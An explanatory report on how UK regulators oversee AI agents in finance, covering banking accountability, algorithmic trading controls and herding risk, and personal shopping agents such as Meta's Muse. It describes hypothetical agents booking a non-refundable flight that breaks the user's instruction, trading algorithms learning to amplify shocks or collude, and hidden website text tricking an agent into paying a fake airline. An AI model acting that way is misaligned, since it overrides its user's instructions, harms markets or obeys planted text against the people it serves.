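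A senior manager who doesn't understand an AI system can still take reasonable steps, such as paying for independent tests, limiting what the agent may do or refusing to buy it. But after the TSB case, a manager who did nothing to learn about the system would find that hard to defend. The FCA has also warned about "overreliance" on AI providers, as O'Hanlon reported in October (*FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026).

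Firms had been raising similar concerns themselves. In February 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank that control concepts were under strain as agents moved into core processes. However, firms at the Bank's roundtables that winter generally supported its broad principles and saw no need for more detailed rules, according to *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (Financial Institutions News, 2026). These positions are compatible because firms like rules that let them choose their methods, even when one of their main methods is becoming less effective. Roundtable participants also said that second-line risk functions, which check the business units' work, were still cautious about AI and might delay its use. Given the survey results, some of that caution seems well founded.

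### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to take a longer-term view. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), came out on 6 July 2026 and considers how AI could change the market by 2030 and beyond. It draws on 140 written submissions, focus groups and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

Mills sets out an "autonomy spectrum" with five labels for the human role, the same ones University of Washington researchers had used. An operator uses AI as a tool, a collaborator plans and acts with it, and a consultant decides after hearing its recommendation. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared. An observer lets it act continuously within agreed limits and monitors the results.

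At the bank with the repayment agent, an approver would read each plan before it took effect, while an observer would look at how many plans were failing. The review expects many firms to move towards observation by 2030, but few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous. It says this will require new skills and "a clearer account of what human oversight actually involves". That account will have to include the figures at which an observer must intervene, because an observer without them would only be reading reports.

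The FCA's *AI consumer research*, which surveyed 5,026 people in April 2026, found that one in five UK adults was open to AI making financial decisions for them. Willingness was highest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high, and it fell as the AI's autonomy rose. About 26% trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and few realised that the usual routes to compensation wouldn't apply. The findings suggest that many customers will want to know when no employee is involved, though stated willingness is weak evidence of what people will do once their bank offers them an agent.

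The review makes seven recommendations to the FCA, which are wider than the supervision of firms' own agents.

| Recommendation | The problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary of what needs FCA authorisation | General-purpose AI tools may shape financial decisions without clear oversight |
| Strengthen system-wide coordination and oversight | Many firms depend on the same models and suppliers |
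| Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the regulatory frameworks | Accountability becomes harder to trace as AI does more |
| Scale up the FCA's AI Lab | Firms need help to develop AI models and systems |
| Enable the foundations for agentic finance | Consumers' own agents will need trusted ways to act for them |
| Build an AI-enabled "agentic supervisory model" | No single firm can see patterns of harm across the market |
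| Develop a public-interest AI service for financial capability | Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice |

Mills concludes that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound". No firm argued for changing the accountability model in the senior managers regime, though many were working out how to keep complying with it as they automated more. The review says firms and regulators will have to work out how the regime operates with more autonomous systems, and Mills writes in the foreword that full autonomy seems unlikely to fit well within the current framework.

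The review's finding that the rules are sound calls for some caution, because Mills helped to build the Consumer Duty, as the foreword says, and the firms that wanted no change are the ones the rules bind. Still, the repayment example mostly supports the review. The law is clear enough about who is responsible. It is unclear about how much a manager has to do to avoid blame, but a regulator can clarify that without new legislation.

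### What the FCA has done since July

The recommendations are not binding, and the FCA's board and executive will decide on them, but some work has started. On 19 October the FCA published Rusu's speech at a Bloomberg event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, published by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), Rusu confirmed in the speech that the FCA was building the review's recommendations into its live work and was itself becoming an "agentic regulator". The plan to become an agentic regulator corresponds most closely to the sixth recommendation. FCA staff, like those at the firms it supervises, will have to check what their agents flag and find out what they miss.

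On 19 November the FCA (2026) launched a collection of real-world examples of AI adoption to help firms spot trends and opportunities. Five days later it published its expectations for agentic AI products.

The publication most relevant to oversight inside firms is the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), a page of good practice and areas for improvement that came out on the same day as Rusu's speech. The FCA produced it in response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which recommended in January 2026 that the regulator publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what assurance it expects from senior managers. The examples come from the FCA's supervision, its contact with industry and its testing schemes. LawFuel lists three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational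 resilience.

Under the Consumer Duty, the bank with the repayment agent should compare results for vulnerable customers with results for everyone else. If 21% of all repayment plans fail but the rate is 35% for customers who have mentioned an illness, the overall rate hides the worst harm. The bank can make this comparison only if the agent records what customers tell it, and the stricter data protection rules apply to health information.

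Governance means that one senior manager is accountable for the agent and receives figures that could reveal problems. Latham & Watkins advises firms to map each use of AI against the FCA's examples and be ready to show evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. For the repayment agent, the evidence might include a dated note explaining why the manager accepted the £200 limit and what they did when failures rose. A file of approvals that records no objections would be much less convincing.

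People discussing oversight are most likely to overlook operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running through disruption. A kill switch is little use if the bank can't manage without the agent. At 4,000 plans a month, the agent sets up about 190 each working day. If an employee needs 40 minutes for each plan, the bank would need 17 people to replace the agent. If the bank moved those people to other jobs after launch, a manager who considers stopping the agent has to choose between bad plans and no plans, and may well leave it running. A bank could avoid this by keeping a few trained staff and a simple fallback, such as a temporary pause on payments for anyone who falls behind while the agent is off.

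David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the FCA's examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects and that AI exposes a gap in senior managers' accountability (Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*). The criticism has some force, because examples show a manager what other firms have done well or badly, but a manager facing a possible fine wants to know how much is enough. The FCA would probably reply that this depends on the firm, and a fixed checklist would invite the box-ticking that the Consumer Duty was supposed to end. As a compromise, the FCA could publish a few worked cases and say in each whether the manager had taken reasonable steps.

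Enforcement may supply such cases. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers warn of tougher supervision and enforcement after the FCA found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies. The prediction comes from people who sell compliance advice, and the failings concern AI in general rather than agents specifically. But firms would probably learn more from a single published decision about a senior manager and an AI agent than from another page of examples.

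### Testing with the regulator's help

The FCA runs two schemes for firms that want to test AI before relying on it. One, the Supercharged Sandbox, is for early experiments. It opened in 2025 in partnership with the chip company Nvidia and gives firms computing power, data and technical help they may lack. A small insurer could use it to test whether an agent can read claims accurately, without giving the agent any real claims.

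AI Live Testing is for firms that have a system almost ready and want to use it with real customers. These firms work with the FCA on how to test the system, what to measure and how to manage the risks. NatWest, Monzo and Santander were among the first participants. Participating firms must still comply with the Consumer Duty, so customers keep its protection during a test.

Live testing is the only one of the two schemes that could have caught the bank's problem. A bank might give the repayment agent 200 real customers, leave the rest to staff and wait for two payments before expanding the agent's use. At the failure rates above, about 42 of the agent's plans would fail, compared with 24 for a similar group handled by staff. That difference would be unlikely to arise by chance, and only about 18 extra customers would have been affected instead of 720. The test would delay expansion by two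 months, which a firm in a hurry may not accept unless a regulator is asking about it.

The results so far are mostly indirect. Both schemes fed into the FCA's October examples, which other firms can learn from, but the examples don't show whether participants built safer systems than they would have alone. The FCA's evaluation of AI Live Testing, due by the end of March 2027, will be more useful if it reports how many systems firms changed or abandoned because of the tests. Firms at the roundtables considered the schemes sufficient and did not want a separate sandbox from the Bank, according to a letter from the Bank and the PRA to ministers, reposted as regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026).

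## AI agents in trading and the stability of markets

The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty both apply to how a single firm runs its own business. In trading, prices depend on what many firms do at the same time, so the market could fail even if every firm supervised its agents well. The UK already has detailed rules for machines that trade too fast for anyone to approve each order. These rules are a good model for overseeing agents inside a firm, but they do much less about several firms' agents acting together.

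### How sensible sales can add up to a crash

Suppose ten investment firms each hold £500 million of the same bond and use an AI agent to limit their losses. Each agent sells £50 million when the price has fallen by 2%, and another £50 million if the fall reaches 6%. Suppose also that every £100 million of rapid selling lowers the price by another percentage point.

If only one agent sells, the fall grows from 2% to 2.5% and stops there. If all ten sell in the same minute, the fall reaches 7%, which sets off a second round of sales that takes it to 12%.

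An overseer at any of these firms would find nothing wrong, because the agent followed its instructions, stayed within its limits and cut the firm's losses in a falling market. A human in the loop would probably have approved both sales. Tests before launch wouldn't have revealed the problem either if the firm had used a simulated market where nobody else reacted.

Nobody outside the trading firms can see everything their AI agents are doing in time to intervene. An exchange sees the orders on its own market, but not the instructions that produced them. The FCA generally receives reports of trades by the end of the next working day. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, meets only a few times a year.

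Chain reactions like this can happen without AI. Shares in AI companies fell sharply after the US midterm elections in November 2026, and some hedge funds deepened the fall by selling to reduce their borrowing, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). In South Korea, funds that use borrowed money to magnify daily returns worsened falls in share prices, because they have to sell when prices drop. Neither episode had much effect on other markets.

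AI agents might make such episodes more common, partly because many firms could build them on the same few models. Members of a consultative group run by the Bank and the FCA also pointed out that suppliers can change a model at short notice (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). One update could alter the behaviour of many firms' agents on the same day. Some members thought failures could spread even between firms using different models, because the firms' systems share other weaknesses.

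In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, warned that a trading algorithm that learns from its profits might discover that making a shock worse is profitable (Hall, 2024; Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE speech monsters in the deep*, 2024). For example, an agent that has bet on falling prices could profit by selling into a panic, even if no one told it to. Hall also raised the possibility that trading algorithms could learn to collude, as pricing agents in shops could.

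Herding is not inevitable. An agent that buys when prices fall too far would steady the market, and could do so faster than a person. In the bond example, one large buyer at the 3% mark might prevent the second round of sales. The danger is greatest when the likely buyers use similar agents and want to sell too.

### The existing rules for algorithmic trading

UK law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human intervention. The definition doesn't depend on the type of software, so it covers an AI agent that places orders as well as a simple formula. The detailed requirements come from a 2017 EU regulation, usually called RTS 6, that the UK kept after Brexit. The FCA and the PRA also have their own rules.

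| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the algorithm away from the live market and have a designated person authorise its use |
| At launch | Limit how many products and venues it trades on, and the size and number of its orders |
| Before each order | Check the order automatically against limits on price, value and volume, and block it if it falls outside them |
| During trading | Have both the trader in charge and independent risk staff monitor activity, with alerts within five seconds of a problem |
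| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all outstanding orders on every venue immediately |
| Every year | Review the whole system and test whether it can cope with twice the heaviest traffic of the past six months |

Under these rules, people are on the loop, meaning they set the limits in advance and watch the results while software makes the decisions that no person could make in time. A firm may send an order that its limits have blocked only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

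Like any kill switch, the emergency function can't undo what has already happened. Using it can also remove buyers from the market, because a firm that offers to buy and sell all day would withdraw all its offers. If many such firms did this at once, anyone who needed to sell would struggle to find a buyer.

AI agents also make the testing rules harder to satisfy. A conventional algorithm normally responds to the same data in the same way each time, but an agent built on a language model may not. Members of the Bank and FCA group saw this unpredictability, along with scale, as the main difference between AI and older trading software. A firm would need to run each test many times, and even then a pass would be weaker evidence of future behaviour than it is for a conventional algorithm.

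### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

The clearest UK example of these controls failing involved a human trader, not an AI agent. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units instead of the dollar value, creating an order worth $444 billion. In May 2024, the FCA and the PRA described what followed in final notices, the formal documents that explain a penalty.

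Citigroup's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell the shares in portions during the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the order. Some European share indices dropped sharply for a few minutes during the sale.

A pop-up window had warned the trader, listing 711 alerts, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could override the warning without reading the rest. Citigroup had no limit that would have rejected the basket as a whole. The FCA also found that the staff monitoring trades in real time took too long to escalate the alerts they received. It fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines included a 30% discount for settling.

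The hard limits stopped more than half of the order without needing anyone's attention, while the 711 alerts stopped none of it. This fits the experiments on permission prompts, in which people approved many unsafe requests. A warning is a poor last defence against a very large loss if the hurried trader who made the mistake can dismiss it. One case can't show that warnings are useless, though, because a mistake that a trader corrects after a warning never leads to a final notice.

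Hard limits also have to be set well. The part of the order that got through Citigroup's limits was more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. A firm using an AI agent should therefore limit the total it can trade in a period as well as the size of each order. Otherwise the agent could split one huge sale into thousands of small ones that each look normal, as Citigroup's algorithm was built to do.

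A tighter limit will sometimes block a large order that the firm intended to place. Having a second person release it takes a few minutes, which seems a reasonable delay to avoid a mistake on this scale. But even perfect limits at every firm would not have prevented the crash in the bond example, because each £50 million sale could have been well within them.

### Breeden's speech at Sintra

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, addressed this problem in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026. She said that the question had broadened from whether firms can use models well to whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together. Trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly.

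"Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," Breeden said, adding that having a human in the loop for everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested several possible responses, including building public policy goals into what agents try to achieve, so that they give some weight to keeping markets orderly as well as to their owners' profit. Authorities might also need a kill switch to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

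Reuters reported the speech as a sign that the Bank saw a need for bespoke AI rules, after years of insisting that existing frameworks were enough (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Breeden's claim was slightly weaker. She said that more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks "may be needed", and she did not propose a rule. The speech was still a notable admission, because the Bank had defended its technology-neutral approach only three months earlier.

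A market-wide kill switch would be difficult to design. Exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading when a price moves too far too fast. A pause gives people time to check what is happening, but agents that were selling before it may resume afterwards. UK government bonds mostly trade directly between dealers and investors, so there is no single exchange to pause. Some members of the Bank and FCA group also worried that a kill switch might cut off something essential, for example by shutting down a system and so blocking payments across the financial system.

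### Simulating a herd of agents

The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, to learn what makes agents herd before it decides how to prevent herding. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), announced on 4 June, describes a simulated market in which agents built on language models act as portfolio managers. Researchers will compare the agents' choices with those of simpler managers that follow fixed rules, to see which conditions make the agents' decisions more or less alike.

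This design could distinguish between several explanations for herding. If agents built on different models still sell together when they read the same news, giving firms a wider choice of suppliers won't help much. If the wording of the agents' instructions matters more, firms could reduce the risk themselves. The project also aims to examine what happens under stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour, according to a BIS summary.

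The project had not reported any results when it was announced. Its findings will be limited because it studies how managers divide money between investments, which is slower than the trading Citigroup's algorithm did, and because simulated agents don't face real customers demanding their money back. The models will also change, so the central banks would have to repeat the work regularly for it to be useful in a crisis.

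### The FPC's assessment in November

The FPC's view of the risk has become more specific over the past year. In October 2025 Hall told MPs that the Bank did not then see a systemic risk from AI in markets, according to the journalist Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. In March 2026 the FPC warned that risks could grow rapidly and asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England (2026), *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*). A week before the FPC's November meeting, Hall warned again that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and leave markets short of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski (2026), *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

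At that meeting, on 19 November, the FPC judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited. This is consistent with the October survey, in which the Bank of England and the FCA found that few firms let agents trade. But the FPC said that actions each firm intended could combine to produce a destabilising result. It wants firms to test and monitor whether agents remain aligned with their objectives, instead of assuming that they do. Firms' internal controls, including human involvement, would need to evolve, and the authorities would need to assess whether system-wide safeguards were adequate.

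The FPC extended the argument to agents that manage ordinary people's money. If many of them moved savings out of a bank on the same piece of news, deposits could drain away faster than in a traditional bank run, even if each agent was serving its owner well. Suppose a bank can meet withdrawals of £2 billion before it needs emergency help. Customers withdrawing £100 million an hour would give it 20 hours to arrange that help, but agents withdrawing £1 billion an hour would leave it only two hours.

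### The dispute over "wait and see"

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests specifically on AI-driven market shocks, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year. Designation gives the regulators powers over suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system.

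The Bank rejected the charge on 1 April in a letter to the MPs (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). It listed years of work, including principles it issued in 2023 for managing the risks of models, and regular surveys and meetings with firms. The Bank agreed that stress tests were valuable and described scenario analysis and the herding simulations, but did not commit to a separate AI test. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and other disruption.

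Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the Bank's efforts "to some extent" but was "perplexed" by the Treasury's apparent inertia in designating suppliers (Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). The Treasury designated five further suppliers on 17 November. Designation should help if a shared supplier breaks down, but it wouldn't stop agents that are working normally from selling at the same time. The FPC says that the regime only partly addresses some of the risks from frontier AI.

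The Bank can point to the limited use of trading agents and to binding rules that already apply to them. The Citigroup fines show that regulators enforce those rules. Rules on herding would also be hard to write before anyone knows what causes it, and a badly designed market-wide stop could do more damage than the agents.

The MPs can reply that most of the work in the Bank's letter is research, monitoring and discussion. Three months later, Breeden conceded in a speech that the frameworks weren't built for autonomous agents, and in November the FPC was still saying that someone needed to assess the system-wide safeguards. If adoption can rise as quickly as the Bank says, it would be too late to start designing those safeguards after the rise.

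"Wait and see" is an unfair description of the Bank of England's research, but a fairly accurate one of its approach to herding, because no new protection exists so far. The Bank's letter promises to act "when justified" without saying what would justify it. The Bank could set a trigger in advance, such as the share of government bond trading that agents carry out, and publish the figure each year so that MPs could see how close it was to the trigger.

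## Personal AI agents that shop and pay for their users

Personal AI agents can compare prices, book travel and pay bills for consumers. Users have to oversee these agents themselves, but they have no risk team and probably little interest in reading logs. UK regulators spent more than a year preparing for these products before Meta launched one called Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026. The regulators won some changes before the launch, mostly by persuasion, but nobody has settled who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

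### Thirteen months of preparation

The regulators began with the DRCF's *Call for Views* (2025), which was published on 10 October and gave companies, academics and campaigners until 6 November to reply. The DRCF asked how existing rules helped or hindered agents, where the law most needed clarifying, and what informal help firms would find useful. The call imposed no duties, and the DRCF said it did not plan to give advice or guidance in response.

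In its reply, the banking trade body UK Finance (2025) urged the regulators not to introduce new rules or guidance prematurely, and to focus on specific points of real uncertainty. One such point is who pays for an agent's mistake, which was still unresolved a year later.

In its foresight paper of 31 March 2026, the DRCF warned that undisclosed partnerships might shape what an agent recommends, and that users might find it hard to switch providers. It wanted businesses to help consumers understand what they had delegated. The paper was not binding on companies or the regulators. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) said it covered the risks well but offered few remedies.

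On 30 October the four DRCF members issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents and how the regulators would work together as more people used them. A joint statement can't create new duties, but the laws it described already bind firms. A provider that launched afterwards could hardly claim to have thought agents were exempt.

In their letter of 16 November, the regulators told the Chancellor, two secretaries of state and the minister for AI what they were doing and what they expected of firms bringing personal agents to market. They wrote that some firms had been constructive, but "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The quoted passage doesn't name the firms. Like the earlier documents, the letter has no legal force of its own.

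Loosemore's main complaint was that the government had not published a position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens. An agent that makes a mistake in a benefit claim could do more damage than one that buys the wrong shoes, and consumer law wasn't written for mistakes of that kind.

The regulators became firmer with each document, but none of the four documents requires a company to tell the regulators about an agent before launching it, so their influence depended on companies choosing to talk to them.

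### Meta launches Muse

*Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reported that Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada by 9 November and was due in the UK within weeks. Muse launched there eight days after the regulators' letter. *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK* (Clifton, 2026) described it as the first agent product that a Big Tech company had launched in the country.

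*Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent in the UK* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse is free for adults and works on phones, on the web and inside WhatsApp. Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and easyJet were connected to it at launch. Meta says Muse can book travel or chase a refund, and can keep working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. It asks for the user's approval at certain points, such as before it sends an email or buys something. The experiments on approval prompts suggest that the protection this gives depends heavily on what the user sees before agreeing.

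Talks before the launch produced some results. In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the regulator had told Meta in advance that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public is affected because an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from people who never chose to use it. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme with the ICO.

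Meta also revised Muse's terms of use in talks with the CMA, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). This is the best evidence that acting before launch can work. Changing an unfair term before millions of people accept it is much easier than compensating them later.

The CMA did not say which clauses Meta had revised, so it is hard to tell how much the changes achieved. The CMA expects similar products in the UK in the coming months, and if it published the clauses, other providers could correct their own terms without separate negotiations. The ICO's scheme has a different weakness, because the next provider may not volunteer.

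### When an agent needs the FCA's permission

The FCA published its expectations for agentic products on the day Muse launched. Much of the page is about the regulatory perimeter, the boundary Parliament has set around financial activities that need authorisation. Authorisation is the only compulsory check before launch in this area. A firm that needs it must satisfy the FCA before it starts trading, and can commit a criminal offence by trading without it.

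*UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that an agent may cross the regulatory perimeter when it moves from giving information to starting transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing or making investment decisions. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that the FCA says may need authorisation. The list might apply to a personal agent as follows.

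| What the agent does | Regulated activity it may involve |
|---|---|
| Explains how overdrafts work | Probably none |
| Collects balances from the user's accounts at three banks | Account information services |
| Tells the user's bank to pay an airline | Payment services |
| Finds a loan and introduces the user to the lender | Credit broking |
| Recommends that this user move savings into a particular fund | Financial advice |
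| Passes on a lender's invitation to apply for a card | Financial promotion |

Some of these activities involve no transaction, so a provider can't assume it is outside the perimeter just because its agent never touches money.

The FCA says that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, which depends on what the business does. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 exempt companies that give technical support to payment firms without ever holding customers' money, such as a company that hosts a bank's servers. But the exemption does not cover services that start payments or collect account information, which are two of the most useful things a personal agent could do.

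The boundary is harder to apply to an agent that knows its user. If a chatbot says that index funds tend to have low fees, that is general information. If an agent that remembers the user's salary, debts and plans to buy a house says the same thing, it may look like advice to that person. The agent might give advice in one conversation but not the next, even if the provider never designed an advice feature. The FCA accepts that personalised context makes these questions complex, and plans to keep assessing products as they change. Some products will need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later.

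The page adds no new rules, but the FCA can already intervene when a firm offers regulated services without authorisation, and says it will if necessary. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards matter more, because few people will remember a disclaimer when an agent asks them to approve a payment.

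The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers. When it published its page on the sprint, it had not set a date, but firms could register their interest. The sprint would be a good opportunity to work through real products and say whether each one falls within the regulatory perimeter. In July, the Mills Review had recommended securing and adapting that perimeter.

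### Why banks block agents

The FCA also wants banks and other regulated firms to prepare for contact from customers' agents. A firm should work out how to confirm that it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The firm should then consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, or from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities it would take on.

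Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide and NatWest have moved to block AI agents from customers' accounts. The FCA's questions help explain why a bank would do this. When someone enters the right password, the bank may not be able to tell whether it was the customer, the customer's agent or a thief. It also can't see what the customer told the agent to do. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank normally has to refund it.

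Some American banks have instead told customers that they must bear any losses if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked (Collins, 2026, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*). UK banks have less freedom to do this because the Payment Services Regulations limit the losses they can leave with a consumer, which gives them a stronger reason to block agents altogether.

Agent providers and their users have a good case too. An agent that can't check a balance or pay a bill can't do much of the household administration people most want to hand over. People who struggle with online banking, including some disabled people, may gain the most from an agent that can do these things. A bank that excludes outside agents also protects any agent it develops itself from competition.

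Open banking may offer a compromise. Since 2018, this system has required UK banks to give authorised payment firms access to customers' accounts with the customer's consent. The firm has to identify itself to the bank. An agent provider with the right authorisation could use this route instead of the customer's password.

A bank can easily justify blocking unidentified software that logs in as the customer. It would be much harder to justify refusing an authorised firm just because it uses AI, since the regulations require objective reasons connected with fraud or unauthorised access. The FCA has not told banks to allow or block agents, so for now each bank has to decide which ones to accept.

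### A £184 flight on the wrong day

A user asks an agent to book a flight from Manchester to Lisbon on Friday 12 March 2027 for under £200. The cheapest seat that day costs £236, so the agent buys a non-refundable seat for £184 on the Saturday. The user, who has to be at a wedding on Saturday morning, discovers the mistake when the confirmation email arrives.

The user is almost certainly bound by the contract with the airline. Software has no legal personality, so a court would probably treat the booking as the user's own. English law sometimes releases people from a contract they made by mistake, but generally only if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. This airline sold an ordinary ticket and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The 14-day right to cancel online purchases doesn't cover flights. Some airlines let passengers correct errors shortly after booking, so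 the user should contact the airline first.

Under the Payment Services Regulations, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in a way agreed with their bank. The bank must usually refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next working day.

Banks also have to check that the right person is paying. For most online payments they ask for two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The check normally covers the amount and the recipient. Here it would confirm that the user was paying £184 to the airline, but it would not cover the flight date, so every part of the payment system could work correctly without revealing the agent's mistake.

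The answer depends on how the agent paid.

| How the agent paid | Did the user authorise the payment? |
|---|---|
| The user approved a screen showing the airline, the price and Saturday's date, then confirmed the payment in the bank's app | Almost certainly, even if the user didn't notice the date |
| The user did the same, but the screen showed only the airline and the price | Almost certainly, because the user agreed to pay the airline £184. The user's complaint is against the agent's provider |
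| The user had let the agent spend up to £200 from a saved card without asking | Unsettled |
| The agent entered the user's banking password and read the security code in their messages | Arguably not, but the user may bear the loss if sharing the password was grossly negligent |

In the third case, the user could argue that the permission covered only a Friday flight, and that the bank had never agreed to accept consent through an agent. The bank could reply that the user saved the card, set the limit and let the agent make payments within it. The bank's argument seems stronger to the extent that the regulations require consent to a payment rather than to a purchase, and a bank can't check every customer's private instructions. But if courts accept this argument, users will bear the risk of every mistake an agent makes below its spending limit.

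The fourth case shows how an agent can undermine a security check. The bank asks for two kinds of proof because a thief is unlikely to have both, but an agent with access to the user's passwords and messages can supply both. Under the regulations, a record that someone used the correct details does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment.

Fraud makes the legal position even less certain. Hidden text on a website might trick the agent into sending the £184 by bank transfer to a fake airline. UK banks must reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters deceive into making such transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. But here the fraudster deceived the agent without the user's knowledge. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the user should get a refund under the ordinary rules. If it counts as authorised but nobody deceived the user, neither set of rules clearly applies.

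In a passage from the Sintra speech quoted by Burges Salmon, the Bank of England's Breeden said the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards include how users securely consent, especially to multiple transactions, and who is liable for mistaken or fraudulent ones. Breeden also warned of "walled gardens", in which each AI company and payment system develops its own way for agents to pay. A user's protection might then depend on which system the agent used.

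### Who might owe the user a refund

The airline probably owes nothing, because it is ready to provide the flight it sold. Paying by credit card wouldn't change much. For many purchases over £100, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes the card company share responsibility if the seller breaks the contract or makes a false statement, but this airline has done neither. The bank owes a refund only if the payment was unauthorised.

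The most obvious claim is against the agent's provider, since its product did not follow a clear instruction. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that contracts to provide a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill. A paid agent would probably fall under this rule or under the Act's standards for digital content.

The Act's quality standards for digital content generally apply only if the consumer paid for the content or received it with something they paid for. A user of a free AI agent might argue that they had a contract with the provider because they gave the provider valuable data in return for a service. The courts have not settled how that argument applies to free AI agents.

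The provider's terms might also require users to check every purchase. A consumer isn't bound by an unfair term, but a term requiring users to check a clear summary could well be fair. The provider would have a good defence if the approval screen showed "Saturday 13 March, non-refundable", but a poor one if it showed only "Lisbon flight, £184". Product liability law, which may be reformed, mainly covers injuries and damaged property, so it is unlikely to help with a wasted fare.

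Authorisation affects where users can complain as well as which firms may offer a service. A customer can take a complaint about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If the agent's provider isn't an authorised firm, the user would probably have to go to the small claims court, which few people would do for £184.

A reasonable rule would make the provider pay when its agent departs from a clear instruction without telling the user. The provider designs the approval screen and can fix a fault for every user, whereas each user sees only the errors in their own purchases. Providers might respond by charging for agents or restricting what the agents can buy. They could also dispute what the user asked for, so the rule would need reliable records.

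### What user control requires

On 30 November, the FCA said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, and outlined good and poor practice for firms (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). An agent that shops and pays needs limits on more than price.

A spending limit is the simplest control, but it would not have stopped the £184 flight, which was within the user's £200 budget. Ten such purchases would each fall within a £200 limit but cost £1,840 in total, so the user also needs a weekly or monthly limit. The bank or card company should enforce both limits, so that an agent can't exceed them even if it misunderstands an instruction or a fraudster manipulates it. A card number that works only for one retailer and up to £200 would be safer than giving the agent the user's main card.

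The agent should ask for confirmation before any step that is costly or hard to reverse, but not before every small purchase, because that would cause consent fatigue. The screen should show how the result differs from the request, for example: "You asked for Friday. This flight is on Saturday and you can't get a refund." In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer unsafe requests when the screen explained the consequences. An agent that has overlooked the date may also leave it out of its summary, so ordinary code should compare the booking with the original request.

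Users must also be able to withdraw an agent's authority. They can generally withdraw consent to a future payment, but not to one the bank has received and can no longer stop. Closing the app may not be enough, since Muse can continue a task afterwards. A proper stop button would cancel tasks in progress and cut off the agent's access to saved cards, email and shop accounts. It should then show the user which purchases have already gone through.

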